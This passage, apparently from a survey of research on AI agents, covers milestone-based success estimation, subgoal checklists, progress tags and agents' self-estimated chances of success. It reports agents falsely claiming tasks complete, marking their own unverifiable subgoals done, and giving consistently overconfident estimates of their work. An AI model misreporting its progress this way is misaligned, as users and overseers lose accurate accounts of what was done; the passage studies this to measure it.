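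In general, for n milestones in a fixed order,

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the chance of reaching a milestone after reaching the previous one. Without that condition the product can be badly wrong. If 80% of all attempts reach each milestone, the share that reach all five could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on whether the misses fall on the same attempts.

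Phuong and colleagues proposed this method in 2024 for tasks that agents almost never complete. The evaluator starts the agent with the earlier milestones already done, using a human solution or a saved state from an attempt that got that far, and counts how often it reaches the next one. This can save a lot of work. Suppose a task has ten milestones with a 50% chance each, so one full attempt in 1,024 succeeds on average. There is a 38% chance that a thousand full attempts would all fail. A hundred attempts at each milestone, also a thousand in total, would typically give an estimate within about a third of the true value.

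Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. They chose tasks where each step depends on the last. GPT-4o attempted most of them, and GPT-3.5-turbo attempted the easier ones. For each task they ran 100 full attempts and 100 attempts per milestone, and asked the model to submit its intermediate answers for checking.

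They then graded the full attempts in two ways. When an attempt counted as a success only if every intermediate answer was right and in the right order, the method worked well, and the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the method consistently underestimated the success rate, and the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks.

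The method underestimates success because its formula counts only attempts that pass every milestone in a fixed order. An agent can fill in a crossword in any order, or get an intermediate answer wrong and still finish correctly. The error compounds across milestones. Suppose that in half of the cases where the agent misses one of the five milestones, it gets past that step another way. Its real success rate per step is then 90% rather than 80%, so it completes 59.0% of attempts, while the method still estimates 32.8%. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to be worse in work such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent could sensibly start with any of several jobs.

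Starting the agent from a human solution could shift the estimate in the opposite direction, because the agent never has to build on its own mistakes. Højmark and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting from the agent's own successful attempts.

An agent could use the same formula during a task. After three of the five milestones, its chance of completing the task would be 0.8², or 64%. However, it would need records of many earlier attempts at the same task. If those records left out the alternative routes, the agent would give up or ask a person for help too often.

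### Partial credit and full completion

Many benchmarks give partial credit for unfinished or imperfect work. In WebShop, an agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a written request. Its purchase gets a graded score and counts as a full success only if it meets the whole request. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentages below. The last row shows its own results, and the other rows come from an earlier paper.

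| Agent | Average graded score | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 23.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 with Reflexion | 55.8 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5 trained with MileGPO | 90.3 | 78.6 |

Partial credit can reverse the ranking of two agents. Qwen2.5 with Reflexion had a much higher average score than Gemini 2.5 Pro but completed far fewer purchases.

In one failed attempt, the agent was asked to buy a kelly green shirt in size x-small with a youth fit, for less than $40. It found a suitable shirt at $16.99 and chose the color and size, but bought it without choosing the youth fit. The attempt still scored 0.9, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of success. The score would have been more useful just before the purchase, when the agent could have fixed the order with one more click.

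### A checklist that the agent fills in

Designers rarely write milestones for ordinary requests, so in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) had a model write them. Their agent works on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks on sites such as GitLab, Reddit and an online shop. Without a checklist of milestones, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in 48% of attempts, mostly by repeating the same actions.

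Before the work starts, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the request and the current page and writes a short list of subgoals. For a request to look through one's GitLab to-do list and open the first item, it wrote four:

1. Open GitLab and log in to the right account.
2. Go to the to-do list page.
3. Review the active items.
4. Open the first item.

At every step, the same model reviews its screenshots and actions to assess which subgoals it has reached, whether it has completed the current one, and what should come next. It marks each subgoal as 1 (reached) or 0 (not reached) and adds the result to the context for its next action. For example, after it opened the to-do page, the checklist was 1, 1, 0, 0.

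The page address is good evidence for the second subgoal. The third subgoal was to review a list, which leaves no trace on the website. The same model set this milestone, did the work and checked it, and it marked the milestone as done because its own earlier reasoning had listed the items.

#### How well the checklist tracks success

Wang, Gooding and colleagues compared finished checklists with final success in a set of recorded attempts by a smaller trained agent. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. Of the attempts that succeeded, only 60% had completed every subgoal. If the agent refused to stop until its checklist was full, it would therefore reject 40% of its correct work, often because it had found a valid route that skipped a subgoal. (These rates fit counts as small as 38 successes among 48 full checklists, and 63 successes in all, so they could easily be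 off by several points.)

The share of subgoals completed was more useful for ranking attempts, with an AUROC of 0.84. Attempts with more completed subgoals succeeded more often. The AUROC may be too high because the researchers revised the instructions for writing subgoals until they did well in this kind of comparison, and because the attempts came from different tasks, so a full checklist may partly be a sign of an easy task. It also doesn't measure how well a partly completed checklist predicts success while the agent is still working.

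#### What the agent gained

With the checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, or about 15 more tasks. The gain was largest on GitLab, from 30% to 50%, while the rate on Reddit fell slightly. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce an overall difference this large about one time in sixteen. Extra reasoning may also explain part of the gain. When Wang, Gooding and colleagues varied the model's reasoning budget, a fixed 8,192 tokens per step gave a success rate of 32.5% but took more than 19 seconds per step. The checklist agent did about as well with a budget that varied with the difficulty of the step.

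With the checklist, the share of attempts that got stuck fell from 48.4% to 39.9%, but the share in which the agent stopped with a wrong result rose from 9.5% to 12.0%. More attempts reached a point where the agent could stop, so this rise does not mean that it became worse at deciding when to stop. Among attempts that ended in success or a wrong stop, a little under 30% were wrong without the checklist and about 27% with it. The checklist mainly helped the agent avoid getting stuck and did little to improve its final judgment of its own result.

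#### Using the checklist in training

MiRA, a method from Wang, Gooding and colleagues, also uses the same subgoals as training rewards. A final reward for success doesn't show which of a model's thirty clicks helped. MiRA therefore gives each step of a successful attempt a progress value between 0 and 1, which rises in a straight line from one completed subgoal to the next. Suppose a successful attempt completes the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, and ends at step 9. Progress is then 1/3 at step 2, 1/2 at step 3, 2/3 at step 4 and 0.87 at step 7.

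A second model learns to predict this value, P, from the request, the actions so far and the current page. During training, the agent's reward for a step is

reward = official reward + α · [P(after the step) − P(before the step)]

where α sets the weight of the extra term. A separate part of the system still learns from final success alone, to keep the agent from collecting subgoals for their own sake.

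The open model Gemma 3 12B solved 30.9% of the tasks after ordinary training on examples and 43.0% after MiRA. WebRL, an existing reinforcement learning method without subgoals, reached 35.1%. Without its progress predictor, MiRA levelled off at about 35%, so the subgoals seem to account for roughly eight points. MiRA also did worse with a different rule for updating the model, reaching only about 33%. When its estimate of an action's value left out the actual returns from the rest of the attempt, its success rate fell to about 25% early in training, then recovered to a little over 37%.

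Training made wrong stops more common. MiRA's agent got stuck in about 21% of its attempts, compared with 33% after ordinary training, but it stopped with a wrong result in about 31%. Of the attempts that ended in either a success or a wrong stop, about 42% were wrong. Wang, Gooding and colleagues give two reasons. Training rewards the actions that end a successful attempt, so the agent learns to end attempts even when it is unsure. The model that judged success during training also tended to accept an attempt that reached the right page without checking the details of the answer. They consider the trade-off preferable because an agent that reaches the end is more capable than one that gets stuck. For a user who acts on the result, though, a stuck agent may do less harm because the failure is easy to notice.

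### Milestones learned from scored attempts

MileGPO is a method for training agents on tasks that have an official score. It derives milestones from statistics instead of having a model write them. The agent attempts the same task eight times, and the algorithm combines the attempts into a graph in which each point is a state and each arrow is an action. Attempts that pass through the same page share a point.

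An earlier method, GraphGPO, rewards actions that lead to states closer to a successful end, measured in steps on this map. Actions often tie under this rule. In WebShop, 72.7% of pairs of actions taken from the same state led to states equally far from the goal, as did 54.4% in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. MileGPO tries to break these ties by rewarding movement towards milestones and penalising movement towards traps, which are states that failed attempts visit repeatedly and successful attempts never visit.

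Every state on a successful path is a candidate milestone. With the weights that Qian and colleagues used, its score is

score = max(p(v) − p, 0) + m(v) + 0.25 · C(v)

where p(v) is the success rate of the attempts that visit state v, p the success rate of all eight, m(v) the share of successful attempts that visit v, and C(v) a measure from 0 to 1 of how many paths meet there.

Suppose four of the eight attempts succeed. All eight open the same page of search results, but only the four successful ones select the right shirt size. Opening the search page doesn't distinguish success from failure, since p(v) equals p, but it still scores between 1 and 1.25 because every successful attempt does it. Selecting the right size scores between 1.5 and 1.75. The simplest version of the method counts both equally as milestones, so the agent gets the same reward for opening the search page as for selecting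 the right size.

MileGPO corrects this in two stages. It first weights each milestone by its score. It then checks whether the actions leading to the milestone bring the agent closer to the goal and lead to success more often than other actions from the same state. If three of four attempts succeed after one action and one of four after another, the first action has an advantage of 50 percentage points. Milestones supported by these checks gain weight, and the others lose some or all of theirs.

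The table gives success rates in percent for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The ALFWorld tasks used settings that the model had not seen in training.

| Training reward | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal only (GraphGPO) | 91.5 | 74.8 |
| With milestones of equal weight | 89.7 | 73.8 |
| With milestones weighted by score | 90.9 | 77.2 |
| With the check of individual actions as well (MileGPO) | 94.6 | 78.6 |

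Milestones alone did no better than the method without them, though it is less clear that they did harm. Qian and colleagues repeated the final tests three times but trained with only one random seed, so a difference of one or two points could come from random variation in training.

Recorded WebShop attempts also contained 569 pairs of actions that started from the same state and tied under GraphGPO, although one came from a successful attempt and the other from a failed one. Milestones of equal weight ranked the action from the successful attempt higher in 17.0% of these pairs, and weighted milestones did so in 26.5%.

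Qian and colleagues' main example of a corrected tie is the shirt order, which shows how hard it is to assign credit. The successful agent searched for prices under $40, while the failed one searched for prices from $40 to $50. The weighted milestones favor the first search, which respects the request, and Qian and colleagues present this as the right correction. But both searches listed the same shirt at $16.99, and both agents opened it and chose the same color and size. The visible difference came later, when only the successful agent selected the youth fit. Rewarding the better search is reasonable for other tasks, but the search probably didn't decide the outcome of this one.

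### Asking a model what stage it has reached

It takes much less work to ask the agent how far it has got. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) found that 13 of 17 widely used frameworks for running agents, which they chose by hand, let a signal from the model decide whether to continue. Six of the 13 don't need an explicit report and stop when the model replies without calling a tool. Others look for a set phrase in the reply or wait for the model to call a special finishing tool.

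The experiment on explicit reports used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of a telecom company or a shop. An added instruction told the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: still gathering information, ready to act with nothing changed yet, something changed but the task unfinished, or completed. The tags did not include a probability of success.

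The researchers determined the true stage without using the agent's tag, by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. If nothing had changed, they accepted either of the first two tags, because the environment's state is the same in both stages. If something had changed, they counted the task as complete if the benchmark's conditions for success held, and as unfinished otherwise. In the 20 tasks where the right outcome is to transfer the customer to a human, the agent also had to have made the transfer for the task to count as complete. An early version of the rule left out this requirement and counted those tasks as complete from the first message, until an audit caught the mistake.

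Of eleven models that did all 114 telecom tasks, four almost never wrote the tag, and the other seven wrote it in at least 93% of the messages that required one. The table gives the percentage of messages with the correct tag for seven models. The middle figures for Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6 are approximate values calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Nothing changed yet | Changed but unfinished | Complete |
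|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5 | 16 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4 | 54 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

On 106 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 was right 94.7% of the time in the middle and 63.6% at the end. The models ran with different amounts of reasoning, so these numbers can't be used to rank them. But they show that a model can be accurate at one stage and unreliable at the next, which a single accuracy figure for progress reports would hide.

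#### Format errors and errors of judgement

The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra depend on how their replies are parsed. GPT-6 Astra put every reply inside a wrapper written in JSON, a format for structured data. The program that looked for tags rejected all of these replies, so the model scored zero at every stage. Once the researchers removed the wrapper, it was right every time in the middle of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol used the wrapper for about a third of its replies, and removing it raised the model's mid-task score from 28.6% to 42.3%.

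A program that expects an exact format would treat GPT-6 Astra's correct reports as missing, though a programmer could fix this with a few lines of code. GPT-4.1's tags were almost always in the right format, but those it gave in the middle of a task were almost always wrong.

#### Reports of a stage that has already passed

When a model did worst in the middle of the task, 82% to 90% of its well-formed wrong tags there named a stage before the first change. The other 10% to 18% marked the task as complete. These false completion tags would make a program that stops on "completed" stop too early, while the other wrong tags would not affect it. For GPT-4.1, false completion tags made up somewhere between 9% and 17% of all messages in the middle of a task.

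Wrong tags were often repeated within an attempt. In 67% of the attempts by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 with at least two such messages, every tag was wrong, so asking again a few messages later would add little. These attempts were concentrated in tasks where the customer's phone had several faults, which may explain some of the errors. An agent that has fixed one fault and is looking for the next is still gathering information, so the first tag may seem to fit. This doesn't excuse misuse of the second tag, which is defined to mean that nothing has changed. GPT-5.5 used it twice after making changes in a task it went on to solve.

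The newer models' errors after completion are also easier to understand than their scores suggest. When GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 chose the wrong tag after completion, they always chose an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion after transferring a customer to a human (0 of 18 messages), perhaps because a transfer doesn't solve the customer's problem. Apart from transfers, it also never reported completion before the customer had written something like "it works now" (0 of 42). In the remaining 75 messages, sent after the customer had confirmed the fix, it chose the correct tag 65 times. The phone may work in the environment before the agent has any way to know, and waiting for the customer to confirm it takes an extra message or two but avoids a false accept.

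False completion looks worse in a version of the benchmark that has no customer, so the agent ends the task itself. In one run, the model declared the task done and the program stopped, although the measured connection speed was 27.5 Mbps and the task required at least 200 Mbps. When the model's own signal ended the attempt, GPT-4.1 earned no credit on 63 of the 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 earned none on 30, though some of these may have failed for reasons other than a false claim.

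### Reports at scripted points

Wang, Wang and Wu built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support, because researchers can't choose when a report is due in a natural conversation. The conversation up to each test point is fixed text, so every model is tested in the same situation, and the correct answer is set before the model replies.

In one example, the user wants to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After moving the meeting, the agent has to tell the user what comes next and add the tag for an unfinished task. It can fail by notifying the participants instead of reporting, leaving out the tag, writing the tag in the wrong format, or claiming that the task is complete.

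The table gives the percentage of correct responses at the four points where a report was due.

| Model | Waiting for information | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.5 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 75.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 62.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 34.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.2 |
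| Qwen3.5 35B | 21.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 54.6 |

The dip in the middle resembles the one on τ²-bench, but the cause is different. Wrong tags lowered the scores by at most 13.6 points after the first step and by less than 2 points elsewhere. In most failures, the model either gave no report or made a tool call instead. A score of zero for Qwen3.5 122B therefore doesn't mean it misjudged its progress.

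Some of the tool calls may not be bad for the user, who did ask for the participants to be notified. Two models often called a tool instead of writing a message even when no one had asked for a tag, and asking for one made this more frequent. The results also differed between the two settings. Claude Opus 5 was right 98.8% of the time at the end of a StageIF task, compared with 63.6% on τ²-bench.

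#### Attempts to improve the reports

Telling the model the true stage hardly helped, which fits the finding that wrong judgement was not the main problem. A reminder at the end of the conversation reduced the share of responses with missing tags at the two middle points from 25.4% to 16.6%. About half of responses still made a tool call instead of a report, and correct responses rose only from 11.4% to 14.0%. In four models whose reasoning could be switched on and off, reasoning changed scores at the stages before completion by −12.5 to +7.5 points, far less than the gap of 52 to 88 points between those stages and the end.

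When models gave no progress report, a separate follow-up question about what stage the task had reached got the right answer in 98% of 2,654 cases. However, the right answer was always "needs information", so a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%. The question did not correct wrong reports. In all 820 cases where a model had claimed completion too early, it repeated the claim.

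In another experiment, the model's reports also changed although the task stayed the same. The researchers took away the tool for the second step and told the model that another system would handle that step. The step remained undone, but false completion tags rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses. The tag may be reasonable if "completed" means that the model has nothing left to do, but a program that reads it as "the user's task is finished" would still stop too soon.

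### Letting the report stop the work

Finally, Wang, Wang and Wu used the reports to determine whether the work continued. Under the tag rule, the session ended if the model claimed completion or if a reply had no tag. Under the tool rule, the model needed no tags, and a reply without a tool call passed the turn to the user. Eight models attempted the 12 tasks six times under each rule, and success depended on the environment's state.

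The models completed 40.8% of the tasks under the tag rule and 53.8% under the tool rule, a difference of 13.0 points with a 95% interval from 7.1 to 19.4. Under the tag rule, where the controller trusted the models' reports, missing tags ended 22.7% of the sessions, while false claims of completion ended only 1.6%.

The average depends heavily on one model. Qwen3.5 35B completed 2 of 72 attempts under the tag rule and 51 under the tool rule. Without that model, the difference shrinks to about 5 points. Qwen3.5 122B did 25 points worse under the tool rule. The two rules also came with different instructions, and only one set included a request for tags, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the rule itself. A gentler rule, under which the model was asked for a missing tag before the session ended, might have done much better.

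Under the tool rule, the agent handed the turn to a user who had nothing to add in 45.5% of the sessions, and the work stalled. The researchers also tested a controller that ignored the model's reports, checked the environment's state and prompted the model to continue until the task was done. The models completed 40.8% of the tasks when the prompt only said to continue, and 81.1% when it also said to use default values for anything they didn't know. But this controller had access to an official score of whether the task was finished, which an agent in ordinary work lacks.

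## Experiments that ask an agent for its chance of success

Researchers can ask a model directly for the probability that its work will turn out right, whereas a progress report gives only the stage a task has reached. Early experiments asked for this probability on single answers to questions, which are much quicker to produce and grade than a repaired program.

### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured two such probabilities in models of up to 52 billion parameters.

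P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that a particular answer is right. The model first answers a question, such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" The researchers then show it the question with its answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as its next output, not a percentage it writes.

When the prompt contained no solved examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 solved examples from the same set of questions made calibration reasonably good. An agent doing ordinary work has no such examples unless someone has graded earlier tasks of the same kind. Showing the model several of its own answers to the question also helped, but less for programs and worked mathematics than for short answers.

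P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. To train a model to predict this, Kadavath and colleagues had it answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They trained an extra output on the model to predict the label, so the ideal prediction for this question would be 67%.

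The largest models' predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task, where they were mostly too low. The predictions also changed with new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

### From one answer to a whole task

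Kaddour and colleagues extend P(IK) to agents with P(IS), short for "I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

Here I is the information available when someone asks for the estimate, such as the issue text, the repository, part of the record of the work, or a finished patch. P(IS) for the same bug fix can therefore change several times without any estimate being a mistake.

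Completing a task as an agent differs from answering a question correctly. A model can answer a trivia question by writing a short text from what it already knows. To fix a bug, it has to find the relevant code, run commands whose results it can't foresee, and notice its mistakes early enough to repair them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that errors can compound from step to step, and that it may be impossible to label a single step as right or wrong.

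P(IS) is also harder to check than P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues could compare P(IK) for one question with the share of the model's 30 answers to it that were right. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, an attempt could take about 15 minutes and each model tried each task once, so they could only check the estimates across many tasks.

### Estimates before and after the work

The experiment used 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which on average require changes to 107 lines in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the project's history, but it could not run code or change anything. In the first version, it gave its estimate before the attempt, based on the issue and the repository. In the second, it gave its estimate after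 the attempt and also saw the patch, already applied. In the third, it was also told to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

| Model and base rate | Question asked | Mean estimate | AUROC (95% interval) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.35 |
| | After the work | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.42 |
| | After a search for bugs | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.30 |
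| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After the work | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| | After a search for bugs | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.38 |
| | After the work | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.37 |
| | After a search for bugs | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) | 0.24 |

(Some of the mean estimates come from adding the published overconfidence to the base rate.)

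Every mean estimate is far above the base rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. A forecaster that gave the model's base rate for every task would have had a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' best scores were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

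The estimates also ranked the tasks poorly. Of the seven AUROC intervals in the table, only the one for Claude's estimates after a search for bugs lies entirely above 0.5.

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information. None of the differences is significant on its own. If timing made no difference and the models' results were independent, all three would still favour the earlier estimate one time in eight. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch distracts the estimator from the difficulty of the task. In their example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success and pointed out that the exact name of the setting would be hard to know without an outside reference. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch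 failed.

Taking the higher of the two estimates for each task gave the best AUROC for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but the worst calibration error (ECE). Taking the lower estimate gave better calibration than the estimate made after the work, but improved AUROC little or not at all.

### Falling confidence during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also gave the estimator the record of the work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. The table shows the mean estimates in percent.

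| Model | Base rate | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 |

The average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 points of each other. If the estimates had fallen because the estimator noticed trouble, they should have fallen further in failed attempts. Claude's estimates instead fell a little more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), though with three models tested, this could be chance. By the 75% mark, Claude's average was below its base rate. A rule that stopped work whenever the estimate fell below 20% would have ended many attempts that went on to succeed.

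Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two. Its later estimates might therefore have helped separate successes from failures, but Gemini solved only 22 tasks, so the 95% interval around 0.64 runs from about 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.78.

The wording of the prompt may partly explain the fall. The prompt included questions about whether the agent had found the root cause and whether it showed signs of confusion, and an unfinished repair can look doubtful even when it is going well. That would also explain why Claude's average estimate rose from 17% to 61% once there was a complete patch to judge.

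### What a search for bugs adds

Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and reduced the ECE for all three models, but it more than doubled the cost of an estimate. One patch that failed was meant to add a new identifier to the search results of Open Library, an online catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after finding that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

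That reviewer clearly found something, but average calibration can improve even when the estimator spots no faults. For example, when most patches fail and the estimates are far too high, subtracting 12 points from every estimate improves calibration without changing their ranking. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the prompt lowered the estimates for patches that passed and for patches that failed. A prompt that helps the estimator recognise bad patches should lower the estimates more for those that failed.

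| Model | Fall for patches that passed | Fall for patches that failed | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered every estimate by about the same amount, so there is no sign that it added information. It may have added information for Gemini and Claude, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

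The prompt also made the models disagree more. An estimate above 50% counted as a prediction of success. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. After searching for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Agreement between different models is therefore weak evidence that a patch works, even when each has looked for bugs.

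### Rescaling the estimates

If a prompt only lowers the numbers, a formula can do the same job for less money. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which in its simplest form turns an estimate x into

new estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b))

with a and b chosen to fit the official scores. This reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary estimates after the work from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt.

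The ECE of 0.01 probably makes the method look better than it is. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of test tasks or cross-validation (repeatedly fitting the formula on some tasks and testing it on the rest). If the researchers fitted a and b on the same 100 tasks they used to compute the ECE, a value near zero is almost guaranteed. Fitting this formula in the usual way makes the average new estimate equal the observed success rate, so if all the new estimates fall in one bin, the ECE is exactly zero. On 100 new tasks of the same kind, a constant estimate learned from the first 100 would typically miss the observed success rate by about 5 percentage points from sampling variation alone.

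Even perfect calibration would not make the estimates useful for choosing which patches to review. Rescaling with a positive a leaves the order of the tasks unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Suppose the scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width that overlap enough to give this AUROC. At a base rate of 35%, about two thirds of the calibrated estimates would then lie between 29% and 41%, and practically none would exceed 50%. Under the earlier review rule, which lets a patch skip review only if its estimate is above 75%, a person would review every patch. The rescaled estimates would behave almost exactly like those of Forecaster A, who gives every task 35%.

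### Limits of the experiment

The estimate after the work came from a new instance that saw the patch but not how the agent had produced it. An agent that has reproduced the bug and watched its tests fail and then pass might know more. Letting the estimator run code might not help much, though. Cuadron and Gupta found that reviewers in BOBA-Bench, who could write and run tests, judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time on a difficult selection of cases.

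A bias towards patches from a model's own family can't be the general explanation for the high estimates. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

Each model had only 22 to 35 successes. That is enough to establish a gap of 34 to 55 percentage points between the estimates made after the work and the actual success rates, but not enough to determine whether the estimates tended to be slightly higher for successes than for failures or no higher at all. OpenAI also judged roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken, and wrong verdicts on those tasks could make any difference in estimates between successes and failures look smaller.

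### Asking the agent that does the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked agents to estimate their own chance of success as they worked. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents could run code and make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the agent stated the probability that it would resolve the issue, and it gave one more estimate after submitting. The researchers told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than success on the task.

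All ten models were overconfident throughout. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became substantially less so. For four of the ten, the AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap in confidence between solved and failed tasks opened early and then narrowed. For several Sonnet models, the AUROC rose again when they reviewed their submitted work. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

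Sonnet's confidence rose, whereas Kaddour and colleagues measured falling confidence. The two studies used different models and tasks, and one asked the agent about its own work while the other asked an observer to look for signs of trouble, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Neither pattern is a sound basis for deciding when to stop.

Frequently asking an agent for its chance of success may also affect its work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of having agents track their uncertainty. Average success across five benchmarks and five models was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with the most elaborate.

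### Estimates with money at stake

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure and whether they act on their estimates. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline. The model could solve half the tasks, so on average it would earn nothing by accepting every contract and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it could solve. The researchers showed the model the results of its earlier contracts and told it in the prompt that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence.

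After eight contracts, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little but learned to accept about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it earned more by becoming more cautious, without getting better at recognising which tasks it could solve.

Each model fairly consistently accepted when its estimate was above a certain threshold and declined when it was below. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that the stated estimates reflect what guides the models' choices. However, each model had to write its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so a model that had just written 40% may have declined to be consistent. The experiment shows that a model can act sensibly on an estimate it has stated, but not that the same estimate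 would have guided its choice if nobody had asked for it.

### Results from newer models

The newest models in the experiments above date from late 2025. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 26 engineering tasks such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours per task. The official score measures how well the result performs on hidden cases, so the models predicted a score from 0 to 100 instead of a probability of success.

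All fourteen models predicted scores that were too high, by 21 points on average. They also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time, but did so in 55% of runs. In 44% of runs, the true score fell below the range.

Much of the error came from assuming that work would do nearly as well on hidden cases as on those the agent could try. The agents expected to score 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases, but they scored about 18 points lower. Agents that knew their score on the visible cases still overestimated the hidden score by 18.5 points. In half the runs, the agent named the risk that its solution might not generalise, yet the predictions for those runs were too high by just as much. Cole and colleagues obtained these predictions by showing each model the log of a finished run. Estimates that the agents made while working were also too high, by 25 points, so using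 a separate estimator doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence.

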